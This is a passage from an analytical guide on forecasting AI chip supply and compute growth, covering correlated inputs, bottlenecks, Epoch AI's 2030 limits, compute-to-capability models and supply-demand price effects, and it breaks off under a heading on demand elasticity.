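Inputs that tend to move together give a wider range. Correlation measures this tendency on a scale from −1 to 1, where zero means no linear relationship and 1 means the inputs move in lockstep. For n inputs, each with a spread of one doubling and a correlation of ρ between each pair, the width in doublings is √(n + n(n − 1)ρ). With three inputs and a correlation of 0.5, this is √6, or 2.45 doublings, and the range is about 18 million to 546 million. At a correlation of 1, the width is three doublings and the range is again 12.5 million to 800 million, so stacking the extremes amounts to assuming that the inputs always move together.

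The total is more likely to exceed 800 million than all three inputs are to double, because it can also exceed 800 million in other ways, such as one input quadrupling while the other two each rise by about 40 per cent. The probability of a joint scenario depends heavily on the correlations between its inputs. If the inputs are independent, the total exceeds 800 million in about one case in 460, and all three inputs double in one case in 8,000. With a correlation of 0.5, those chances rise to about one in 46 and one in 200.

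To project how many AI models would exceed various thresholds of training compute, Epoch AI defined a "conservative" and an "aggressive" scenario by taking extremes for three inputs: investment in the largest training run, the number of models released each year, and the number close to the largest in size. This is a reasonable way to illustrate how far the results could move. But unless the three inputs are perfectly correlated, the result is more likely to fall between the two scenarios than any single input is to fall between its own extremes.

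### When one input limits the rest

The smallest of the capacities for logic wafers, memory and packaging limits output, so multiplying them is wrong. Suppose each could support a median of 100 million H100e, with the same range of half to double as before, and that the three are independent.

In this distribution, the median output is about 71 million, not 100 million. Output reaches 100 million only if all three capacities are at or above their medians, and the chance of this is ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. The median output is the level that all three capacities exceed half the time. Each must exceed it with a probability of 0.794, because 0.794³ is 0.5. The 90 per cent range for output is about 41 million to 115 million.

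| How the forecaster combines three inputs | Low (million H100e) | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply, stacking the extremes | 12.5 | 100 | 800 |
| Multiply, correlation 0.5 | 18 | 100 | 546 |
| Multiply, independent | 30 | 100 | 332 |
| Take the smallest, independent | 41 | 71 | 115 |

A forecaster who took the median of each input and reported the smallest median would get 100 million, which is 40 per cent too high. The error comes from replacing each uncertain input with a single number before looking for the bottleneck.

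Downward shocks also affect output much more than upward ones. If the median capacity for packaging doubles to 200 million, median output rises by only about 12 per cent, from 71 million to 79 million, because memory and logic still limit it. If packaging alone halves to 50 million, median output falls by a third, to 48 million.

Packaging, for example, was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four largest designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. TSMC then expanded that capacity, and their share fell to 80–85 per cent. But HBM was already becoming scarce, and Epoch AI expects that shortage to last through 2027. An upward shock to packaging would therefore have been valuable in 2024, but on its own it would add little today.

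Correlation between the inputs widens the range when they multiply, but it raises the median when the smallest input sets the limit, because good years for memory then coincide more often with good years for packaging. In this example, a correlation of 0.5 raises the median from 71 million to about 78 million, and perfect correlation returns it to 100 million.

Stanford's teaching calculator treats the slowest-growing input as the bottleneck, which can greatly understate supply growth when that input starts out in surplus. Its default annual growth rates are 45 per cent for chips, 35 per cent for networking, 28 per cent for memory bandwidth and 15 per cent for energy, so it calculates that energy limits supply growth to 15 per cent. But if power stations could run 200 million H100e while the world had chips for only 100 million, with enough memory and networking for both, chips would be the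 initial limit. After one year there would be chips for 145 million and power for 230 million, so supply would have grown by 45 per cent. Power would become the limit after three years, by which time supply would have roughly tripled, compared with the calculator's increase of about half.

Two of the calculator's other settings can lead to the same kind of mistake. The memory setting is the rate at which memory gets faster with each generation of chips, which cannot be compared with the total number of chips made or gigawatts built. The demand setting is the amount of computing that users consume, growing at 310 per cent a year, but consumption cannot outgrow supply for long. The course page calls the calculator a "pedagogical toy" and warns that its factors are not really independent.

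### Four limits on training runs by 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 study is a good example of a bottleneck forecast that uses levels. Epoch examined whether training compute for the largest models could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030, and estimated the largest training run that each of four limits would allow.

| Limit | What the study expected by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
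| Electric power | 2–45 GW for one US developer, spread over several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 20–400 million H100e for training | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Delays as chips exchange results | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Tokens are the fragments of words, images or sound that a model learns from. The range for data is the widest because developers usually enlarge a model along with its training data, so the compute they can use grows with the square of the data. The high estimate of tokens is 50 times the low one, so the high estimate of compute is roughly 2,500 times the low one. The latency limit arises because each batch of training data must pass through every layer of the model before the next batch can begin. Faster chips do not remove the delays between them.

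Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. This is close to the middle of the range for power, the tightest of the four limits, because the limits are far apart and the looser ones seldom matter. In the example with three equal capacities, by contrast, the median output was well below each capacity's own median. The median for chips alone is 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so if power became plentiful, the largest run could grow by a factor of about 4.5 before chips became the typical limit.

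The power estimate combines inputs in several ways. Epoch AI expected US data centres to grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030, or about 15 per cent a year. Other uses would take 60 GW of the 90 GW and leave 30 GW for AI, ten times the 3 GW of 2023. The largest company might have a third of the AI power and use 80 per cent of its share, or about 8 GW, for one training run.

AI's share is what remains after other uses, so it is very sensitive to the total. If total data-centre power grew by 10 per cent a year, AI would have about 11 GW in 2030, compared with nearly 60 GW if it grew by 20 per cent. Applying the 15 per cent growth rate directly to AI would also be badly wrong, since AI's power grows by 47 per cent a year in the central case.

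The study also takes the larger of two numbers where developers have a choice. They can train at one site, with 1–5 GW of power, or across several, where the network between sites could become a limit. Only one of these routes has to work, so a shock to single large sites matters less if developers can train across several, whereas they have no such alternative if the supply of chips falls.

### What has changed since 2024

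Power has grown much faster than the study assumed. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the world's AI data centres had about 30 GW of power in the last quarter of 2025. If the US had 72 per cent of this, in line with its share of compute, it already had about 22 GW, more than two-thirds of what the study expected for 2030. The study had deliberately stayed within the forecasts of utilities and analysts. By December 2025, Epoch AI's researchers were arguing that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought.

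Single sites have also reached the range that the study gave for 2030. According to Epoch AI, the New Carlisle data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has about 1.1 GW of power. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. This pace may be hard to sustain because larger sites take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that xAI completed Colossus in 122 days, while very large sites usually take one to three years and Meta's Hyperion cluster of more than 1.5 GW may take four or five.

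The forecast for chips has held up well. The study projected that the number of chips would grow by 30–100 per cent a year and the speed of each new chip by 44 per cent. Together these would multiply computing power by 1.9 to 2.9 each year, and Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. But the study projected that electric power would become the binding limit by 2030, followed by chips, while the shortages of 2025 and 2026 have mostly been in packaging and memory.

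The study's assumption that training runs will be three times as long by 2030 also looks optimistic now. Longer runs spread the same work over more time, so they need less power. With runs of that length, better chips and lower-precision arithmetic, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 6 GW. Epoch AI later forecast that the length of runs would grow by only 10–20 per cent a year, because developers want to try new methods sooner. At 10 per cent a year, runs would be only 1.8 times as long by 2030, and the same run would need nearly 10 GW. Developers who stop lengthening their runs could use more chips at once instead, as Epoch AI points out, but this would increase the demand for chips and power.

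The study left out whether companies would be willing to pay. It called a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP feasible if developers chose to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. Capital spending on AI is now approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI estimates that once OpenAI and Anthropic run out of other companies' chips to rent, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year for the two companies to keep quadrupling their compute, even as computing gets cheaper. The calculation should therefore include the money available as another limit, which depends on what AI earns.

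The training runs are harder to check. The largest known run in mid-2026 was still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Fourfold growth a year from 5 × 10²⁵ in mid-2024 would have reached 8 × 10²⁶ by then. The gap may mean that developers have put more compute into other work, or only that they have stopped publishing figures for their largest runs.

### Choosing the correlations

The data on AI chips covers too few years to measure most correlations directly. Forecasters can instead ask what would cause two inputs to move together and how much of each input's uncertainty comes from that cause. If a shared cause accounts for half the variance in the logarithm of each input, and the rest is independent, the correlation between the logarithms is 0.5.

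For example, investment pays for both chips and power stations, so a change in investors' confidence would affect both. If these two inputs have a correlation of 0.5 and a third is independent of them, the 90 per cent range for the product of all three is two doublings either way, or 25 million to 400 million H100e in the earlier example. Giving every pair a correlation of 0.5 just because all the inputs relate to AI would make the range too wide.

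The 2024 study chose its correlations this way and gave a reason for each. It set the correlation between growth in data-centre power and growth in chip production at 0.5, because companies that invest heavily in chips will also invest in power. It set the correlations between stocks of text, images and video at 0.7, because an internet with more of one probably has more of the others.

Two of the printed correlations seem to have the wrong sign. The study gives the length of training runs a correlation of 0.5 with both growth in power and growth in chip production, because developers will train for longer if power or chips are scarce. But that reasoning implies a negative correlation, since slower growth would go with longer runs. The study does use a negative value, −0.7, for run length and chip efficiency, where the reasoning is almost the same. The table may contain a misprint, or the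 model may treat scarcity in a way the table does not explain.

The sign of the correlation makes a large difference. If power and run length each range from half to double their baselines, and compute is their product, a correlation of 0.5 gives compute a range of 0.3 to 3.3 times its baseline. With a correlation of −0.5, the range is only half to double, because longer runs partly make up for scarce power. A negative correlation is worth considering whenever people can respond to a shortage of one input by using more of another.

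Measurement errors can have common causes too. Epoch AI treated each uncertain number as independent of the others when it estimated how much packaging, memory and logic the four largest designers used. That assumption is sensible for a wafer price and a manufacturing delay, which come from different evidence, but less convincing for Nvidia's and AMD's stocks of unsold AI chips, which Epoch AI estimated by the same method. If the method overestimates Nvidia's stock, it probably overestimates AMD's as well, so the combined estimate is less certain than calculated.

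A single correlation also models disasters poorly. In a standard model with a correlation of 0.5, when logic chip production has a 1-in-20 bad year, packaging has an equally bad year only about a quarter of the time. But a war over Taiwan would almost certainly stop both at TSMC. Raising the correlation to account for this would exaggerate how closely the two move in ordinary years. It is better to give the war its own probability and calculate the outcome separately with and without it.

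### Monte Carlo simulation and cross-impact analysis

Real forecasts combine dozens of inputs in several ways, so there is seldom a simple formula for the result. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer instead draws a random value for each input from its range, calculates the resulting compute, and repeats this thousands of times. The 90 per cent range runs from the value with 5 per cent of results below it to the value with 5 per cent above it.

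In Epoch AI's 2024 study, the researchers gave a 10th percentile, a median and a 90th percentile for each input and fitted a smooth distribution to these three points. They then sampled the inputs jointly, so that a high value for power tended to come with a high value for chips. The ranges came from published forecasts where these existed and otherwise from the researchers' own judgement. A simulation cannot correct those judgements, so a range that is too narrow stays too narrow even after ten thousand draws.

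Cross-impact analysis, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed in the 1960s, is more useful for events that either happen or do not. The forecaster lists the events, gives each a probability, and fills in a table showing how each event would change the probability of the others. The forecaster therefore has to write down connections that a single correlation would hide.

Berg and Ho describe a connection of this kind. A war over Taiwan would give the US government a stronger reason to start a national AI project, but it would also make it harder for Nvidia to supply the chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a war has a 5 per cent chance, and that the chance of a national project is 50 per cent with a war and 10 per cent without one. The project then has a 12 per cent chance overall:

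0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.12

About a fifth of the cases with a national project (0.025 out of 0.12) also include a war, in which the supply of chips collapses. An estimate of the project's average effect should therefore give these cases a weight of one-fifth. Treating the project and the war as independent would reduce that weight to 5 per cent and make the project look much more productive than it would be.

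The two methods work well together. A cross-impact table can supply the probabilities of war, export controls and a national project, and the simulation can draw a combination of these events before it draws the ordinary inputs. But the table soon becomes laborious to fill in, because ten events have 90 possible effects on one another, and few forecasters have good evidence for more than a handful.

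### Why detailed scenarios seem too likely

People often find a scenario easier to believe when it has more detail, even though adding a condition can never make it more likely. Psychologists call this the conjunction error. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the US and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group how likely it was that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group gave the higher probability, even though their outcome was a special case of the first group's.

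The invasion supplied a reason for the break, and people tend to judge how likely a story is by how well its parts fit together. They can make the same mistake with compute scenarios. "The world makes twice as many AI chips as expected in 2028" sounds like a bold guess. It sounds more reasonable if the scenario adds that customers pay for SK Hynix's new lines, ASML delivers its machines early and TSMC expands its packaging to match. But if each of these three steps has a 70 per cent chance, given the steps before it, all three together have a 34 per cent chance, and chip output might still not double.

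Epoch AI's 2024 study gives an upper bound in which TSMC devotes all of its advanced production to AI chips until 2030, raising the limit from chips about tenfold. This would require memory makers to supply enough HBM, packaging to grow as quickly, and makers of phones and computers to lose all their advanced wafers. The study presents this as a hypothetical maximum. It should not serve as a high case because, under the bottleneck rule, any two of these changes without the third would give only a small part of the gain.

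A forecaster can guard against the error by estimating the overall probability of the outcome before writing the scenario. She might first estimate how likely production is to double for any reason, and then how much of that probability comes from the particular sequence of events she has in mind. If she rates the sequence as more likely than the doubling, at least one of her estimates is wrong.

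## From the chip stock to AI capability

To forecast AI capability from the world's chip stock, a forecaster has to estimate how much of the stock one developer uses, how much of that compute goes into improving its models, and how much better the models become as a result. The effect of a shock to chip supply can shrink or grow at each of these steps.

### One developer's share

Dean expected the leading AI company's share of the world's AI compute to rise from 5 per cent at the end of 2024 to 20 per cent at the end of 2027. He puts the growth in share at 1.5x a year. Combined with 2.25x annual growth in the world's stock, this gives the company 3.4x as much compute each year. He rounds quite heavily, since going from 5 to 20 per cent in three years takes 1.59x a year, and he uses 1.4x when he projects training runs. Over three years, the company's compute grows 46-fold if its share grows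 1.59x a year and 31-fold if its share grows 1.4x a year.

Dean forecast that around the end of 2025 the leading company would have 9 per cent of 18 million H100e, or about 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million, which was 10 to 15 per cent of the AI compute running at the time. Dean's forecast was very close to this estimate, although the growth rates behind it were inaccurate.

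| Annual growth | Dean's forecast | Epoch AI's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| World stock | 2.25x | About 3x |
| Leading company's share | 1.5x | About 1.3x |
| Leading company's compute | 3.4x | About 4x |

OpenAI's share grew more slowly than Dean expected, but faster growth in the world's stock more than made up for it. No company's share can keep rising indefinitely, and once it levels off, the company's compute grows only as fast as the world's stock. In Dean's figures, the company's growth would then fall from 3.4x to 2.25x. A forecast that continues 3.4x growth into the 2030s assumes that world production speeds up, even if the forecaster never mentions it.

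A developer can also avoid part of a shortage by increasing its share of the world's chip stock. If the stock is 10 per cent below its baseline, a company that expected to use 11 per cent can keep all its planned compute by raising its share to 12.2 per cent. This may be difficult and expensive, since much of the cloud market is already under long-term contract.

Ownership is a poor guide to who uses the chips. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but it allots about half of its capacity to its cloud business. Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind, Google's frontier laboratory, used slightly under half of Google's total. Meta owned more compute than OpenAI rented, but in mid-2025 roughly half of Meta's compute ran the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta probably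 used less than half of the world's AI compute.

### Training, experiments and deployment

Dean then divides the leading company's compute among its uses. He calls the shares a best guess rather than an informed forecast, and the later ones depend on AI 2027's story about automated research. The last column combines the change in each share with 60-fold growth in the company's total compute.

| Use | Share in 2024 | Share in late 2027 | Growth in compute |
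|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 20% | 30x |
| Generating training data | 20% | 22% | 66x |
| Research experiments | 4% | 35% | 525x |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 6% | 360x |
| Serving customers | 33% | 13% | 24x |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 4% | 120x |

Applying the 60-fold growth to training runs would give twice Dean's figure, while applying it to experiments would give about a ninth of his figure.

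The shares for 2024 are doubtful. Dean puts training at ten times the compute of experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes in one version of its forecast that training takes only about a tenth of a developer's research and development compute, based on an Epoch AI analysis which found that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments. Some of the gap may come from definitions, since a large trial run could count as training or as an experiment.

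If experiments take most of the compute, a developer that runs short can protect its next big training run by cancelling some experiments. The next model would then arrive on time and look unaffected by the shortage, but the developer would have fewer new methods to use in later models.

### Turning a shock into a delay

The effect of losing half a developer's compute is easier to judge as a delay. If compute grows by a factor of *g* each year and a shock divides it by *s*, the delay in years is ln *s* / ln *g*, where ln is the natural logarithm. When compute grows 3.4x a year, halving it once delays the developer by 0.693 / 1.224 = 0.57 years, or about 7 months. At 2.25x growth the delay is 10 months, because the developer takes longer to replace the lost compute. A shock that doubles compute brings everything forward by the same amount.

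A lasting fall in the growth rate from 3.4x to 2.25x a year would extend the time needed for a 100-fold increase from 3.8 years to 5.7 years.

| Increase in compute | Years at 3.4x | Years at 3.4x, after compute halves once | Years at 2.25x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 100-fold | 3.8 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| 1,000-fold | 5.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |

Halving compute once delays the goal by 7 months, however far away it is. The slower growth rate delays a 10-fold increase by 11 months and a 1,000-fold increase by nearly three years.

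A one-time delay and a lasting slowdown in compute growth produce the same figures in the first year. After one year of 2.25x growth instead of 3.4x, a developer has two-thirds of the compute it expected and is four months behind. If growth then returns to 3.4x, the developer stays four months behind. If growth remains at 2.25x, it falls another four months behind every year. A forecaster who has only the first year's figures has to judge from the cause. A fire at a packaging plant would probably cause a single delay of a few months. A persistent shortage of lithography machines would lower the growth rate, as would the longer lead times of bigger projects, which Epoch AI estimates increase by about a year with every tenfold increase in scale.

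The delay caused by a temporary cut in chip production shrinks over time. Suppose factories made only half of the 33 million H100e that the current trend implies for 2026 and then returned to their planned output. At the end of 2026, cumulative sales would be 31 per cent below the baseline, a delay of nearly five months. A year later, the same missing chips would be only 12 per cent of a much larger total, and the delay would be less than two months. The 7-month delay from halving compute lasts only if later purchases are also half of the baseline.

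### Why algorithms are not a separate factor

Effective compute includes the gain from better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues estimate this gain at about 3.5x a year, though their 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2x to 37x. If a developer's training compute also grows 3.4x a year, its effective compute grows about 12x a year.

If compute growth falls to 2.25x a year, algorithms will also improve more slowly, because researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, which need chips too. Multiplying 2.25 by an unchanged 3.5x for algorithmic progress gives 7.9x a year. That figure is too high because it includes improvements from experiments that the developer would no longer have enough chips to run.

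Whitfill and colleagues use a standard economic model of research to describe the connection:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

*A* is the gain from algorithms so far, *E* is the compute used for experiments, and β and λ are positive numbers. A larger β means further improvements get harder to find more quickly, and a larger λ means extra experiments help more. If *E* grows steadily, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*, and it gets halfway there within months. Ho and Whitfill earlier estimated λ/β at about 0.95 for OpenAI, so algorithms would improve almost as fast as experiment compute grows.

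If algorithmic growth falls in proportion to compute growth, it drops from 3.5x to 2.3x a year, and effective compute grows 5.2x a year instead of 7.9x. This makes the delays much longer.

| Shock to compute | Delay if algorithms improve regardless | Delay if algorithms depend on compute |
|---|---|---|
| Compute halves once | 3 months | 7 months in the long run |
| Growth falls from 3.4x to 2.25x, on the way to 10,000 times the effective compute | 9 months | 23 months |

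The 7 months in the right-hand column is the same delay as for compute alone. Halving compute delays its whole future path by 7 months, and if algorithms depend only on compute, they eventually fall 7 months behind too.

High cases can also count the same experiments twice, in the other direction. Suppose a surge in spending permanently doubles a developer's compute. Training compute doubles at once, and the extra experiments eventually improve algorithms by a factor of 2^0.95, or 1.93, so effective compute ends up 3.9 times its baseline. A forecaster who saw algorithms improve quickly during earlier surges might then multiply by another 1.93 for a separate algorithmic shock, giving a factor of about 7.5, but both factors of 1.93 come from the same experiments.

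### Time horizons under a compute slowdown

Forecasters still have to translate effective compute into what a model can do. Many use the time horizon, a measure from METR, which tests AI models. A 50 per cent time horizon of one hour means that a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

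OpenAI's research compute also grew at a steady rate over almost the same period. Whitfill and colleagues point out that steady growth in compute produces steady growth in horizons if each percentage increase in effective compute lengthens the horizon by a fixed percentage. If algorithms also depend on experiment compute, and training and experiments keep constant shares of the total, the growth rate of horizons is proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of horizons.

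They checked part of this theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family were trained with different amounts of compute but nearly the same algorithms. Across 30 data points, a single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation in time horizon that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. Correcting for models trained on an inefficient mix of size and data raised this to 95 per cent. The estimated slope, 0.454, means ten times the training compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8 if algorithms stay the same.

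This is decent evidence that horizons depend smoothly on training compute, although it covers only two families and the line flattens a little at the top. The test provides no evidence for the more important assumption that algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute, because it holds algorithms constant.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending to 2030, as *The Information* reported them in 2025. Compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then more slowly. This slowdown delays an AI with a one-month horizon at 50 per cent reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. A one-week horizon at 50 per cent reliability is delayed by only two years, because developers make more of the progress towards it before the slowdown begins. METR has since measured faster growth in horizons, so the forecast dates are probably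 too late. Faster progress would also shorten the delays, since developers would pass more milestones before 2028.

The delays could also be longer. When Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve that flattens at high compute, the delay to a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven. Because such a slight bend in the curve makes so large a difference, the available data support few firm conclusions about the longest tasks.

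METR's researchers expected a milder effect. They thought limits on compute would slow horizon growth "somewhat" and that more investment in algorithms would make up for part of the loss. Joel Becker is an author of both papers. The difference between them comes from what investment in algorithms can buy. Hiring more researchers helps if a shortage of people holds back progress, but does much less if the researchers are waiting for chips.

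Whitfill and colleagues tested this by adding researchers to the model. They gave labour about two-thirds of the weight in algorithmic research and assumed that OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6x a year. Halving compute growth then lowered horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. The result changes so little because staff numbers grow slowly. If AI systems did the research and effective labour grew 10x a year, while compute grew 3.4x a year before the slowdown, the same formula and weights would lower horizon growth by only about a quarter.

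The forecast deliberately rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without more chips. For readers who think this is likely, the forecast's delays apply only to the years before it begins.

### From compute to dates in the AI Futures Model

The models behind AI 2027 did include automated research, but they contained other mistakes. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explained them in episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026). The original forecast of progress after AI could fully replace human programmers assumed that the company got no more chips. Lifland gave an example using numbers he remembered roughly. If humans alone would need three years to reach the next milestone and AI made research five times faster, the company would reach it in three-fifths of a year. Neither a chip shortage nor a surge in supply during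 that period could change the forecast.

The original model also doubled the rate of algorithmic progress whenever research speed doubled. This is wrong because researchers find the easy improvements first. An AI that could make today's research ten times faster would achieve less in a later year, when the remaining improvements are harder to find.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the replacement, which the AI Futures Project published that December. It works as a loop:

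1. The forecasters supply paths for the leading company's compute and human workforce. The AI Futures Project assumes that both grow more slowly the further ahead it looks.
2. Human programmers and AI systems write code, which the company needs, along with compute, to run experiments.
3. The value of the experiments depends on research taste, meaning skill at choosing which ones to run and learning from the results.
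4. Experiments improve the software, with diminishing returns.
5. Better software, multiplied by training compute, gives effective compute.
6. More effective compute makes AI better at coding and research, which speeds up the next round.

In this model, a chip shortage therefore reduces training compute directly and slows the experiments that improve software. The indirect effect can be large, since most of the progress in most of the project's simulations comes from software. Even unlimited AI programmers eventually help less and less, because they have to wait for experiment compute.

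The main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The December version put it three to five years later than the AI 2027 model had, mostly because of better modelling of automated research. By the time of AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, had moved his median estimate earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

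The AI Futures Project estimates that AI has progressed at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in AI 2027. OpenAI had about as much compute at the end of 2025 as Dean predicted for the leading company, so a lack of chips is unlikely to explain the slower pace. The group has since lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, which suggests that the larger error was in converting compute into capability.

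### What revenue does in the 2026 update

The model requires an estimate of the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder. At first the group based this estimate only on time horizons, so forecasters had to guess whether the milestone meant doing tasks that take a month, a century or longer. The August 2026 update added two other ways to make the estimate, one based on coding uplift and one on revenue.

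Coding uplift is how many times faster software engineers work with AI. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is 2x now, that the excess over 1x doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to 20x. Growing the excess from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028. This simple version doesn't include compute, so a chip shock cannot change the date. The full model also uses uplift estimates, but combines them with projected compute.

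The group compared the leading AI developer's annualised revenue with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters guess what revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder, convert that revenue into a capability score, and use the model to calculate when effective compute will reach that score.

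This model uses revenue only to help estimate when the milestone will arrive, so revenue does not change future compute. Suppose an Automated Coder corresponds to ten times today's revenue. The milestone is then 15 index points away, or one year at the current pace of 15 points a year. If a chip shortage cut the pace to 10 points a year, the model would put both the milestone and the tenfold revenue 18 months away. But the developer's spending on chips would not fall in response to the lower revenue in the meantime, or rise if revenue were unexpectedly high.

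Kokotajlo is somewhat reassured that time horizons, uplift and revenue all give nearly the same date. This agreement is less useful for judging a compute scenario, because all three versions of the full model use the same compute path. If that path is too low, all three dates are likely to be too late. Brendan Halstead, another forecaster, says the group has not updated its input data since December 2025, and that he now expects more capital spending on AI than he did then.

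The update did make the model better for testing cuts in compute. It now simulates the leading company's training run explicitly, so a software improvement takes effect only after the company trains a model with it. This makes very fast progress after the Automated Coder less likely. It also lets the group estimate how much a policy restricting compute would slow development, but someone must first work out how much compute the policy would remove.

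## Adding prices and demand to the calculation

The AI Futures Model requires an assumed path for the leading company's compute. The usual way to choose this path is to divide a dollar budget by the price of a chip. This works for a single small buyer, but not when the buyer is large enough to change the price or when a scenario gives every buyer more money at once.

### Chips at a fixed price

Berg and Ho calculated a figure of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP for their national AI project. They started from an H100's price-performance of 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar, or about $45,000 per chip. They assumed that 80 per cent of each year's $244 billion would go on hardware, that price-performance would improve by 30 per cent a year, and that the chips would run at 40 per cent of their rated 8-bit speed. Their calculation does not raise the price of chips as the project buys more of them.

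That does little harm if the government's money mostly replaces private spending of about the same size. If it came on top of private spending, demand from US buyers would double. If those buyers were the whole market, the short-run elasticities in the worked case below imply that the price would rise by 70 per cent and output by only 17 per cent. The government and private buyers with fixed budgets would each get 41 per cent fewer chips than at the fixed price.

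Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses the same shortcut over a much wider range. The largest hardware cluster of 2030 costs $30 billion in its conservative scenario and $1 trillion in its aggressive one. In both, price-performance improves about 1.3x a year, so 33 times the money buys 33 times the computing power. Epoch AI acknowledges that heavy investment might lead to better hardware and that it does not model this. Heavy investment could also make hardware more expensive, at least for a few years. The aggressive scenario implies up to $13 trillion of training hardware in total by 2030, more than a tenth of world GDP, and purchases on that scale seem very unlikely to leave chip prices unchanged.

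Epoch AI caught part of the problem by checking how much electric power the scenarios required. Early versions needed more power in 2030 than seemed possible, so the researchers cut the largest cluster from $2 trillion to $1 trillion in the aggressive scenario and from about $300 billion to $200 billion in the median one. In a model with prices, scarce power would have made the clusters more expensive and shrunk them without a manual adjustment.

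### Letting the price move

The alternative needs two shocks and two elasticities. The demand shock *a* is the natural logarithm of the change in how many chips buyers would take at an unchanged price. If they would take three times as many, *a* is ln 3. The supply shock *b* is the logarithm of the change in how many chips makers would offer at any given price. As before, *e* is the elasticity of demand and *s* the elasticity of supply. With *q* and *p* for the logarithms of the changes in quantity and price, the two sides of the market are:

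Demand: q = a − e·p

Supply: q = b + s·p

The market clears when both equations give the same quantity. Setting a − e·p equal to b + s·p gives the price, and putting that price back into either equation gives the quantity:

p = (a − b) / (s + e)

q = (s·a + e·b) / (s + e)

The change in quantity is a weighted average of the demand shock, with weight s/(s + e), and the supply shock, with weight e/(s + e), so it always lies between the two. Extra demand increases chip production only to the extent that higher prices lead makers to build more, and extra capacity increases sales only to the extent that lower prices attract buyers.

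Economists also use this arithmetic for food crops. In *Identifying Supply and Demand Elasticities of Agricultural Commodities*, Roberts and Schlenker predict that the US ethanol mandate raises food prices by about 30 per cent. The mandate takes about 5 per cent of the calories the world grows as corn, wheat, rice and soybeans. Dividing 5 by 30 gives an s + e of about 0.17, so farmers and consumers together respond very little to price. If a third of the calories return as animal feed, the shock shrinks by a third and the predicted price rise falls to 20 per cent.

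*Certificates without Electrons?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to electricity in PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States. It first estimates how much extra fossil-fuel generation AI demand causes, then uses a supply curve to calculate how far the price must rise for generators to supply it. The same demand raises the price much less when generators can easily produce more.

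### Demand triples and supply grows by half

Suppose that demand for AI chips triples and makers can supply 1.5 times as many at any price. Multiplying the two increases overstates chip sales, at 4.5 times the baseline. At the old price, buyers want only three times as many chips. With a demand elasticity of 1, they would buy 4.5 times as many only if the price fell by a third, and at that price makers would supply at most 1.5 times the baseline.

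The logarithms of 3 and 1.5 are 1.099 and 0.405. In the short run, with e = 1 and s = 0.3:

q = (0.3 × 1.099 + 1 × 0.405) / 1.3 = 0.565, a factor of 1.76

p = (1.099 − 0.405) / 1.3 = 0.533, a factor of 1.70

In the long run makers can build factories, so *s* is larger. The table uses s = 2.

| | Quantity | Price | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short run, s = 0.3 | 1.76x | 1.70x | 3x |
| Long run, s = 2 | 2.38x | 1.26x | 3x |

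Spending triples in both cases, as it should when *e* is 1. A 1 per cent rise in price then cuts the quantity demanded by 1 per cent, so spending depends only on the demand shock. When supply is more elastic, the same spending buys more chips.

At the 2.5x annual growth in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a 4.5x increase would put production 20 months ahead, a 2.38x increase 11 months ahead, and a 1.76x increase 7 months ahead. If two-thirds of the year-end stock is new, as in 2025, raising that year's production by 76 per cent adds about 51 per cent to the stock.

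### Choosing the demand elasticity

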